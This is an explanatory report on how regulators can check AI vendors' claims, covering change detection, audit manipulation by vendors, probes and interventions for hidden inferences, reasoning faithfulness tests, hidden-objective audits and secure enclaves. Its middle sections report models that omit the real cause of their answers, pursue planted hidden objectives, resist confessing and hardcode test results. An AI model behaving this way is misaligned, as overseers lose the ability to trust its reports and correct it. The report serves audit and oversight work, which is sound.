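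Tests can also raise false alarms over trivial differences. One service that Zhu and colleagues tried left out the space at the start of each reply, and the matching test flagged it every time. After they restored the space, the test flagged the service only 21% of the time.

All these comparisons need a reference copy, which outsiders do not have for closed models such as Claude. Outsiders can still test whether a service has changed since an earlier date. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (models as served by particular vendors) every hour and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. In just over four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. A year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the endpoints they could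 reach through OpenRouter returned probabilities.

A newer method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's replies. It looks for prompts where two first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie. In a 23-day test of 53 endpoints, the method detected lasting changes at eight. A public notice confirmed one of these, in which the vendor Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Neither method shows what changed, so a regulator who detected a change would then ask the vendor for its change log.

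Resellers deserve particular suspicion because they may not be serving the model they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a test meant to identify the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, while the resellers' supposed copies answered about 37% correctly. The researchers caution that such tests support a finding of substitution but do not prove it. If a reseller sends prompts to another model, the advertised vendor's retention terms may not apply to those prompts.

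### When the vendor recognizes the auditor

All these tests assume that the vendor treats the auditor like any other customer. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report on how Meta responded when Japanese regulators searched its public ad library for scams. Meta found out which search terms the regulators used, ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads that came up, so the library looked cleaner than Meta's advertising really was.

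Most of the theory concerns audits for discrimination, but the reasoning applies more widely. Suppose an auditor sends a lender 400 loan applications, half from men and half from women, to check that the approval rates differ by no more than a permitted amount. To pass, a cheating lender has to change at least this many answers:

(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

If the true gap is one percentage point too wide, that is 0.01 × 200, or two answers. The auditor could hide 20 check questions among the 400, having already learned the lender's usual answers through an ordinary account. Even if the lender can't recognize them, the chance that it changes at least one is only

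1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

An auditor who can question a system only through a channel the vendor controls cannot rule out manipulation by asking more questions. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) proved in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that such an auditor cannot detect a manipulation that meets the standard being tested. For example, an unfair lender can give the same answers during the audit as a fair one would, so no analysis of the answers can distinguish the two.

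*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that a company with a sufficiently flexible model can always game such an audit without losing much accuracy, so regulators need more than black-box access. *Fairness Auditing* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that a company can also pass honestly with one model and then deploy another. An auditor who knows what answers to expect is more likely to notice manipulation, but only if the company does not know what the auditor expects.

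### Making the audit harder to recognize

The simplest countermeasure is not to announce the audit. Regulators can open accounts with ordinary payment details, connect from outside their own offices, and spread their requests over several weeks. Irish officers enforcing the AI Act may use a cover identity for this, but other regulators should check their powers first. The prompts also have to look ordinary. A vendor could easily spot a string of 5,000 random letters or an "x" sent every hour, so a caching test might use a long, normal-looking document with a unique opening.

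Real users can donate copies of their prompts and the replies they received, which the vendor produced before it knew anyone would check them. The auditor compares these with the answers given to the official audit account. This can reveal manipulation even when the two sets of data match imperfectly. In an experiment on income data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues had to guess people's gender from their names and were right 94.2% of the time. They still detected manipulation in 70% of cases, using 127 cross-checks among 750 queries.

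This works because manipulation adds mismatches to the ones that guessing errors cause. An honest company would produce mismatches in about 5.8% of comparisons, or 7 out of 127. If a company had altered a tenth of its audit answers, the rate would be

0.1 × 0.942 + 0.9 × 0.058 ≈ 14.6%

or about 19 out of 127. The auditor must measure the guessing error independently, because a company that supplied the figure could exaggerate it to hide its changes. For a chatbot, whose replies vary anyway, the auditor would compare groups of replies instead of single ones. Donors are also not a random sample of users, and their chats may contain other people's secrets.

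A regulator with legal powers can also compare the audit with the vendor's production logs. It looks up its own requests and a random sample of other customers' requests from the same hours, then checks whether both sets went to the same model version with the same settings. If the vendor keeps no message text, the routing records may be enough. The regulator should choose the hours itself and secure the logs before telling the vendor which accounts were its own.

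For audits that have to be announced, Godinot and colleagues propose that the vendor answer many more questions than the auditor will use. A cryptographic method then lets the auditor retrieve some of the answers without revealing which ones. A cheating vendor has to alter many more answers to be confident of passing, which makes the cheating easier to detect. When several auditors pool their results, each should also keep the raw replies because, according to *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), a company could corrupt the total through one dishonest auditor.

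### When to ask for inside access

Outside testing is enough to refute a vendor's statement if the regulator observes, with only a customer's access, that the statement is false. If the test finds nothing, the regulator can rely on that result only if the same test detected a known example of the problem and the vendor had no practical way to recognize the tester. Otherwise the regulator needs inside access.

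| Statement | What customer accounts can show | When inside access is needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Customers' prompts are kept separate" | A cache shared between accounts | If timings show no difference, or the claim also covers logs |
| "You are using model X" | A very different model, if a reference copy exists | To find mild compression or occasional swaps, or if the model is closed |
| "The model has not changed since its assessment" | That something changed, and roughly when | To find out what changed |
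| "We do not train on your data" | Planted text that the model repeats | If the model repeats nothing |
| "We delete prompts within 30 days" | Deleted text that reappears in the service | In nearly every other case |

The regulator could test the insurer's chatbot through customer accounts, checking whether one customer's details appear in replies to another. It should do this before demanding the contractor's error logs, because the demand would alert the contractor to the audit.

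## Checking claims about what a model computes

To check claims about what a system computes, regulators need tests other than a search for stored data, because a system may recognize a face or guess somebody's ethnicity without leaving any record of it. They also need a definition of what a system computes that doesn't depend on what the vendor intended, and a practical one is what somebody could use the system to do. If somebody could use the system's numbers to tell that two pictures are of the same person, it computes enough to recognize faces, whatever the vendor calls it.

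An overseer can look for suspicious components in the code and compare the system's behavior on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. With white-box access, the overseer can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the model's internal activity. The overseer can then intervene by removing the property from that activity and checking whether the output changes.

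### "It detects faces but does not recognize them"

A face detector only has to locate the faces in a picture. A recognizer also converts each face into an embedding, or template. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a template is designed for comparison with another template. Software that estimates age and gender falls between the two, because its output fits millions of people but the numbers it computes internally may be specific enough to single out one person.

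Identifying a component can settle what a system computes, as finding FaceNet did for the mall kiosks. Descriptions of components are less reliable. Invenda, which made the University of Waterloo's vending machines, wrote that its software could not recognize anyone's identity. But according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's summary, the manuals described software that extracted features from each face and compared them with hundreds of thousands of faces in a software library. Taken literally, that is close to how a face recognition system searches a database, but it could also be a clumsy description of an age and gender classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of faces.

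An investigator with a working machine could test whether the numbers its software computes for each face can identify people. Fifty volunteers of the same gender and similar age would each stand in front of the camera on two different days, in different clothes. For each picture from the first day, the investigator would find the picture from the second day with the closest numbers. If the numbers contain no information about identity, about one of the 50 matches should be correct. Five or more correct matches would occur by chance only about 1 time in 300. The volunteers have to be similar because differences in age and gender would otherwise produce some correct matches.

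Even a detector that wasn't built to recognize people might match two pictures of one person slightly better than chance if the investigator includes the numbers from its internal layers. Calling that recognition would be harsh if the software discards those numbers at once and passes them to no other component. A fairer version of the claim is that nothing that leaves the detector can be used to make such a match.

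The investigator can also disable the suspicious component. If switching off FaceNet in a mall directory made the visitor count inaccurate but left the age and gender estimates unchanged, the company would have a reason to compute embeddings, but still no reason to keep them.

### "It does not infer ethnicity, emotion or health"

A vendor who says that a hiring tool does not use ethnicity may mean that the tool has no field for it, that nobody could work out an applicant's ethnicity from what the tool computes, or that ethnicity makes no difference to its decisions. A regulator should ask which, because a tool with no such field can still treat applicants differently by ethnicity.

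Some AI products do have an explicit field for sensitive characteristics they infer about people. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, audited vendors of AI recruitment tools, with their consent. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes several tools that predicted applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names. Vendors commonly did this to check their tools for bias, but they generally could not show that the guesses were accurate enough for this. One vendor had built a large database of people's profiles from job sites and data brokers, and it let recruiters filter candidates by the characteristics it had inferred. Applicants often did not know about the guesses, which UK law treats as sensitive data even when they are wrong.

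The ICO made 296 recommendations. Vendors accepted 97% and partly accepted the rest. Its auditors read policies and design documents and interviewed staff, which works well for finding inferences that somebody built on purpose but poorly for finding ones that a model learned by itself. The audits did not cover generative AI or emotion detection in video interviews.

The ICO's follow-up, *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026), drew on conversations with more than 30 employers who had volunteered, and was in its own words "not an audit or investigation". It found that many of these employers were probably letting software make decisions without meaningful human involvement. According to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), the ICO had ordered some employers to fix their practices, and 16 companies had acted on its recommendations.

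#### Paired inputs

An overseer can look for an inference that nobody built on purpose by changing one detail of the input and checking whether the decision changes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés under names that suggested different races or genders, and asked whether to interview each candidate. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the prompt also included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

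A vendor that tested only a simple prompt could truthfully report finding no bias, so an overseer should test with the deployer's own prompt. Telling a model to ignore a characteristic such as gender also offers little protection. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés, and all five favored women even when told to disregard names and gender.

Removing names from résumés may not stop a model from responding to race. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymized résumés, saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The open-weight models they tested favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. The models may have been responding to race, but a college also suggests prestige and region, and comparing résumés that differ only in the college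 can't separate these effects.

A similar test works for health. Suppose the insurer's contractor also sells software that flags accident reports for fraud checks, and says that it takes no account of customers' health. The regulator writes 400 invented reports in two versions each. In one the customer was driving home with insulin, and in the other with milk. If health makes no difference, the reports flagged in only one version should be split about evenly between insulin and milk. Suppose the software flags 30 reports only with insulin and 10 only with milk. The gap in the flagging rate is

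(30 − 10) / 400 = 5 percentage points

and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2 times in 1,000. For emotion, the regulator could have an actor record the same sentences calmly and angrily.

Even if the paired test finds no gap, the software may still infer health without using it, or use it only in situations the regulator did not test.

#### What a successful probe shows

An investigator can train a probe to predict applicants' gender from the model's internal activity on many résumés, much as an attacker can train a classifier on stored embeddings. If the probe succeeds on new résumés, the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it.

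Suppose a hiring model reduces each résumé to two internal numbers. One is a, the years of relevant experience. The other is g, which is 1 for a typically female name and 0 for a typically male one. The model recommends an interview for a score of 10 or more, and calculates

score = 2a + 0g

A probe can read gender perfectly from g. But the model multiplies g by zero, so a man and a woman with four years' experience both score 8. Now change the formula to

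score = 2a + 3g

The probe is as accurate as before, but the woman now scores 11 and gets an interview, while the man still scores 8. To tell which formula a model follows, the investigator can set g to 0.5 for everyone. The scores stay the same if the model follows 2a + 0g, but both candidates score 9.5 if it follows 2a + 3g.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on data in which a feature of language was no help with the task, and probes could still reliably read the feature from the models. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, reports that probes can extract a good deal even from a model with random features. One control is to train the same probe on meaningless labels. If it does well on those too, it is memorizing examples. Simple probes are less prone to this than complicated ones, but they may miss information that the model stores in a complicated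 way.

A probe can probably detect gender in the internal activity of a language model that has learned which names usually belong to women, so a regulator that treated every successful probe as a violation would have to fault nearly every language model. A successful probe matters more if the vendor stores the internal activity, because anyone who obtains it could then detect the same property.

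#### Removing the property

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) turned the idea of changing g into a method for real models, which have thousands of internal numbers. Karvonen and Marks used a version of it on four open-weight models. They averaged each model's activity over inputs about White people and over inputs about Black people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction u of length 1 that tracks race. They also found the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction. While the model was reading a résumé, they replaced its activity v with

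v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Here v·u measures how far the activity lies along the race direction. If one group averages 3 and the other −1, the midpoint is 1, so the formula sets this value to 1 for every résumé and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. They did the same for gender, in every layer and at every token.

The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a general knowledge exam. The intervention also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the race direction came from a separate set of invented scenarios unrelated to colleges. This is much better evidence than the paired test alone that the models were responding to race.

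An intervention can also change the output by damaging the model. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared three methods of removing information. With the oldest method, removing random information had a bigger effect than removing the target property in two of three cases. The two newer methods did not have this problem. An overseer should therefore ask what happened when the expert removed a random direction of the same size.

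Another check is to copy part of the model's activity from one input to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, explains that this tests whether the copied information is enough to produce the behavior. If copying only the race component from one résumé to another also transfers the interview decision, it will be hard for the vendor to attribute that decision to something else.

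### "The reasoning it displays is how it reached the answer"

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a deployer might offer this text to a rejected applicant as the explanation. The overseer should first find out whether users see the reasoning itself or a summary that another model wrote. The overseer can then test whether the reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer.

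In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this by planting hints. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favored it. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had presumably made the difference, and honest reasoning should mention it. The measure is

share acknowledged = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

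*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily truer.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models in early 2026. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. When the hint was the user's or an expert's opinion, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees just the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

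These rates depend heavily on the method used to judge acknowledgment. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 switched answers in three ways. The first was a keyword search. The second added a panel of three language models to judge the cases the search missed. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer, rather than just mentioning it.

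| Model | Keyword search | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first among the 12 models by one method and seventh by another. A vendor could choose the most flattering method without falsifying anything, so a regulator should ask for the judging instructions and a sample of the texts. The 39% and 74.8% figures for DeepSeek-R1 come from two studies that used different prompts, judges and versions of the model, so the increase does not show that the model improved.

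Regulators may also learn little about hiring from a good score on exam questions. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. Its reasoning never mentioned either characteristic. A rejected applicant would have received a plausible explanation that left out the characteristic that changed the decision.

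Overseers can also test a model's written reasoning by changing it. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. If a model gives the same answer after someone deletes most of the steps, it probably did not need them.

The displayed reasoning is still worth reading, because any mention of an applicant's ethnicity as grounds for rejection is strong evidence against the vendor. The regulator learns very little if ethnicity isn't mentioned.

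### Searching for a hidden objective

All these tests require someone to name a property first. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic studied the harder case, in which the auditors do not know what they are looking for. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it. The objective was to give the kinds of answers that the model had learned would score highly in training, even when users did not want them. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

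Three of the teams could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find it. This is a fair argument for white-box access, but the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and four teams are too few to show how much the interpretability tools contributed. A regulator that has to choose between the two might do better to demand the training data first.

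The tools have done less well in larger tests since then. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. With an ordinary chat window, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools, which were black-box ones that used another model to write many varied prompts, raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

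On the models that were easiest to audit, five white-box tools raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the agent did nearly four percentage points worse with the tools than without them. When one tool changed a model's activity to make it more honest, the overall success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A regulator should be very careful with a confession obtained this way.

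The agent also failed to use good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into features that people can label, pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. With a model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the same tool raised the agent's score from 1 success in 16 attempts to 8, though the agent succeeded 15 times with some black-box tools.

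These figures come from a small investigating model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and mostly from one family of targets. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that a deliberately planted behavior may be easier to find than one that arises on its own.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) tested black-box auditing by planting biases in models that answer clinical questions and having an AI agent look for them using only prompts and replies. The agent's success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model's written reasoning stated the bias. A black-box audit is therefore most likely to miss a bias that the model never mentions, which a deployer would also miss.

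### Should regulators accept interpretability as evidence?

Regulators have reasonable grounds for looking inside a model as well as testing its behavior. Paired tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of, and examining the model's internals can suggest new ones. Interventions on those internals can also separate explanations that behavior alone cannot, such as whether the model is responding to a college's prestige or to the race that the college suggests. Anyone with the same weights, data and code can repeat the analysis, whereas an interview with an engineer can't be repeated in the same way.

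The main objection to these tools is that nobody knows how often they are wrong about real products. Researchers measure the tools' accuracy on models with planted behaviors, where they know the right answer. An expert also has to choose a layer, a method and a set of examples, and can try many combinations before reporting one. An expert working for either a vendor or a regulator could therefore report only the result that side wants. Few regulators have the staff to detect this kind of selective reporting.

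The objection is strongest when a vendor offers a failed probe as proof that its model infers nothing. A regulator should give the failed probe little weight unless the same probe has found a similar property that someone planted in the same model. The objection is much weaker when an intervention predicts a change in behavior and an ordinary test confirms it. In the insurance example, the paired reports could show that mentioning insulin raises the chance of a fraud check. If removing a health direction eliminates that difference and removing random directions does not, the regulator also has good evidence of the cause. Even without the intervention, the regulator could use the paired reports to find that the contractor's statement was false.

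Before seeing results, the regulator and the vendor should agree on the model version, the layers, the controls and the size of effect that would count as evidence. The regulator should keep the weights, test reports and code, or have the vendor keep them, so that the vendor's expert can repeat the work.

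## Technical proof produced by the vendor's own machines

An inspector who reads the code on a server learns what the server was running that day, but the vendor could install another version afterwards. To verify a promise such as "nobody here can read your prompts", users need a check that happens with every request and does not depend on trusting the vendor. Apple, Google and Meta have each built a service that attempts this with secure enclaves or similar protections. An enclave is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine running on one, whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates so that the machine's owner should not be able to read it.

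### How a phone checks a server before sending data

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The servers have to decrypt each request to answer it, so encryption alone cannot keep the request from Apple. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the phone checks a server first:

1. Apple computes a measurement of each new version of the server software, which is a hash of the code, and adds it to a public log.
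2. When a server starts, its hardware loads only code that Apple has signed, and measures what it loads.
3. The server has a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. A separate security processor guards the private key so that nobody can copy it.
4. The server produces a signed attestation that ties the measurement to its public key. A certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the server's components, shows that the signature comes from genuine hardware.
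5. The phone checks the certificate and looks for the measurement in the log. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
6. If both succeed, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it. The machines that route the request do not have the key.
7. The server answers and deletes the request. Each time it restarts, it also replaces the key to its disk, which makes anything left there unreadable.

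The attestation has to cover the measurement and the public key together. Otherwise a dishonest vendor could show the phone a report from one server and supply the key of another.

Apple also assumes that somebody may break into a server despite all this. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and the phone encrypts each request for only a small group of servers. If the phone encrypts each request for 20 out of 10,000 servers, an attacker who controls one server could read about 0.2% of requests and could not choose whose.

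### What the public log adds

Phones accept only software versions listed in a public log. Apple could still sign a special version for one user and run it on a few servers, but the user's phone would reject it unless Apple listed it there.

Engineers usually build such a log as a tree of hashes. If H is the hash function and A, B, C and D are four entries, the log publishes one value, the root:

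root = H( H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)) )

To confirm that C is in the log, the phone needs only H(D) and the combined hash of A and B. It can compute the rest and compare the result with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this check, so a log with a million entries needs about 20. If the vendor later changed or removed an entry, anyone who had kept an old root could show that the log no longer matched that root.

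A measurement is useful to outsiders only if they can also get the software. Apple publishes each version within 90 days of logging it or when an update replaces it, whichever comes first, so a phone may send data to software that no outsider has yet been able to examine. Having to publish the software still deters Apple from hiding a copying routine in it, but it does not mean that somebody has checked each version before phones use it.

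Apple publishes the finished programs in full but only part of the source code. Experts can analyze a finished program, but this takes much longer than reading source code. Access has already helped researchers find problems. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that in 2026 a researcher using Apple's public test environment found a flaw that could have let an attacker send information out of a server, and received $150,000 for finding it. MITRE's public record *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) confirms that Apple has fixed the flaw.

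Apple also commissions quarterly outside audits of how it prepares, verifies and protects the servers. Apple says the auditor gives no assurance about the AI services themselves. If a vendor offers a certificate like this as evidence of how it handles prompts, the overseer should check the audit's scope before relying on its conclusion.

### Google's and WhatsApp's versions

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for phones. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed it for the security company NCC Group in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. In the version they reviewed, the phone relied on Google to check the servers. The phone encrypted data with a public key built into its software. Google's internal key store would use the matching private key only for a server with a token from Borg Prime, the system that coordinates tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime issued the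 token after checking the server's attestation.

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review and reported 11 issues, none of them high-risk. They concluded that the design protected users well against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still choose to export the data. For example, it could have Borg Prime approve a server that secretly copied requests. The reviewers considered this power unavoidable, because Google also makes the chips that run the models.

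Some of the consultants' other conclusions depended on trusting Google. They lacked permission to run one test themselves, so they watched over a shared screen as Google's staff crashed three programs and showed that no copy of the programs' memory appeared. This is a demonstration rather than an inspection in the grades of evidence used earlier. The consultants also could not confirm that only those three programs handled users' raw data, and they only lightly checked more than 370 connections to other services.

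Only Google and auditors to whom it gave internal access could verify whether someone had compromised its Private AI Compute system. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that the company publishes hashes of its programs and plans to let outside experts inspect the attestations. Publishing a hash is a useful commitment, but outsiders can't learn what a program does from its hash alone.

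WhatsApp's Private Processing summarizes unread messages and suggests replies. WhatsApp encrypts messages between users so that Meta cannot read them, and Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promised to preserve this privacy. Trail of Bits, a security firm, reviewed the system for 12 weeks before the launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025).

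The firm's later account, Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), explains how an attestation could have looked valid while the system was unsafe:

- The server loaded some settings after taking the measurement. An insider at Meta could have used them to run extra code without changing the measurement. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain.
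- The measurement left out tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. False tables could have exposed the enclave's memory. Meta now verifies them as the server starts.
- The app believed the security patch level that the server's firmware reported. Compromised old firmware could have reported a newer level. The app now checks the level against a certificate from the chipmaker AMD.
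- The attestation contained nothing to show when the server had made it. Someone who broke into one enclave once could have reused its report on a fake server indefinitely. Each report now includes a random number from the current connection.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues, partly fixed four, and left eight unfixed, all rated low or informational. Heise online's *Writing Help* reported that a separate review by NCC Group listed another 21. Meta deserves credit for commissioning and publishing the reviews, but they also show how many flaws an attested system can have before outsiders examine it.

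As of April 2026, outsiders still could not fully reproduce Meta's software images from source, so they could not fully confirm that the code they had read was the code the phone was accepting. An overseer should ask for reproducible software whenever a vendor offers source code with an attestation.

### What an attestation does not cover

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. A program that sent every prompt to the marketing department would still produce a valid attestation, so someone has to read the code to find out where data can leave the program.

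An attestation also covers only the machines that produce it. Suppose the insurer's contractor moves its accident chatbot into an enclave. If customers' messages go first to the contractor's ordinary web server, which checks the enclave's attestation and forwards the messages, that server can log them. The enclave protects customers from the contractor only if customers' own devices check the attestation and encrypt the messages so that only the enclave can decrypt them.

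Even this is difficult on a website, because the contractor supplies the code that runs in the customer's browser and could leave out the check for one visitor. An app that everyone downloads from the same store is harder to alter for one person. In the insurer's case, the regulator would have to examine the app or page as well as the enclave.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the main commercial enclaves. They placed a small device between the memory and the motherboard and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks worked only on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail worked on the newer type. The TEE.fail attack took about three minutes and also required control of the server's operating system, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

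The chips' memory encryption was weak because it produced repeated patterns. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that an observer could use these patterns to build a dictionary matching encrypted values to the originals. The researchers used this kind of information to recover the keys that sign attestations. SecurityWeek reported that they also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI processors, which depends on the same enclaves.

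A stolen key is worse than one compromised server. The thief can sign a report for an unprotected machine anywhere, and a remote user cannot tell that the key was stolen, as Keysight (2025) points out in discussing the earlier attacks.

Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves were never meant to resist attackers with physical access. Neither planned a fix, according to SC Media. Their answer is reasonable for a bank that rents a server and worries about other tenants, but less reassuring for a regulator checking a vendor's claim, because the vendor or its cloud provider has physical access to the servers.

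In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, where it uses Nvidia processors and Intel's enclave technology. The design adds protections that may limit such attacks. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the service, so a key from a machine not in the ledger should be useless. For components that could leak data, the attestation also depends on security chips from at least two independent companies, so an attacker would have to defeat more than one company's chip. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so an overseer should ask which ones were active on the date of a given request.

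### Proving mathematically which model replied

Regulators can use a zero-knowledge proof to check which model produced a reply without having to trust a chipmaker. The vendor first publishes a commitment to the model, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each reply, the vendor supplies a proof that the committed model produced that reply from that prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

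Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a vendor claims that A times B equals C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the checker picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The vendor says that C has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 9), but the last number should be 8. If the checker picks r = (3, 5), then Br is (6, 13) and A(Br) is (32, 70). The vendor's Cr is (32, 75), so the checker knows that C is wrong.

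For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this test needs about 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion to multiply the matrices directly. If the checker picks the numbers in r at random from a trillion possible values, a wrong answer has at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate random tests to check the whole model, and they hide the matrices from the checker.

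The vendor, however, has to do far more computing than usual. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues produced a proof for a run of a 13-billion-weight language model in under 15 minutes, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. An ordinary run of a model that size takes seconds at most. At 15 minutes per proof, a million replies a day would need more than 10,000 processors running continuously to make the proofs.

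A regulator could instead ask for proofs of a random sample. The vendor would commit to all of a day's replies, and the regulator would then choose which ones the vendor had to prove. Three hundred proofs at 15 minutes each would take one processor about three days. Frontier models are much larger, though, and a vendor would have to convert the model's arithmetic into a form the proof system can handle.

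Even a perfect proof of this kind does not show what the vendor retains. The vendor could prove that the right model answered a prompt and still keep a copy of the prompt. The regulator also has to compute the commitment from the weights it assessed, or the vendor could commit to a different model from the start.

### Re-running a sample of replies

A cheaper way to check which model replied is to rerun some of the prompts. The vendor records each prompt, reply and model version, along with the random numbers used to choose tokens. Every night it gives the overseer a hash of the day's records, so that the overseer can detect any later changes. The overseer picks some records at random, reruns their prompts with the same random numbers on a trusted machine that has a copy of the weights, and compares the replies. That machine could stay in the vendor's building, disconnected from the internet,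 to protect the weights from theft.

An honest vendor's replies will not always match exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the sum to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A busy server may group requests differently from a quiet one, which changes the order of the additions.

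These tiny differences can change a word, which then affects every later word. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to an open-weight model 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different replies. It then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions did not depend on other requests, and all 1,000 replies matched. In a separate speed test, a set of requests took 42 seconds with this method instead of 26.

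The overseer can avoid that slowdown by allowing for small differences. The trusted machine reads the recorded reply instead of generating a new one, and computes a score for every possible token at each position, including the effect of the recorded random numbers. The vendor's token should have the highest score or one very close to it. If the best token scores 12.31 and the recorded one 12.30, rounding probably explains the difference. If the recorded one scores 9.80, another model may have produced it. Adam Karvonen and colleagues showed in 2025 that a test of this kind could distinguish a model from its 4-bit compressed version almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Ordinary customers don't have the vendor's random numbers, so their statistical tests often miss compression.

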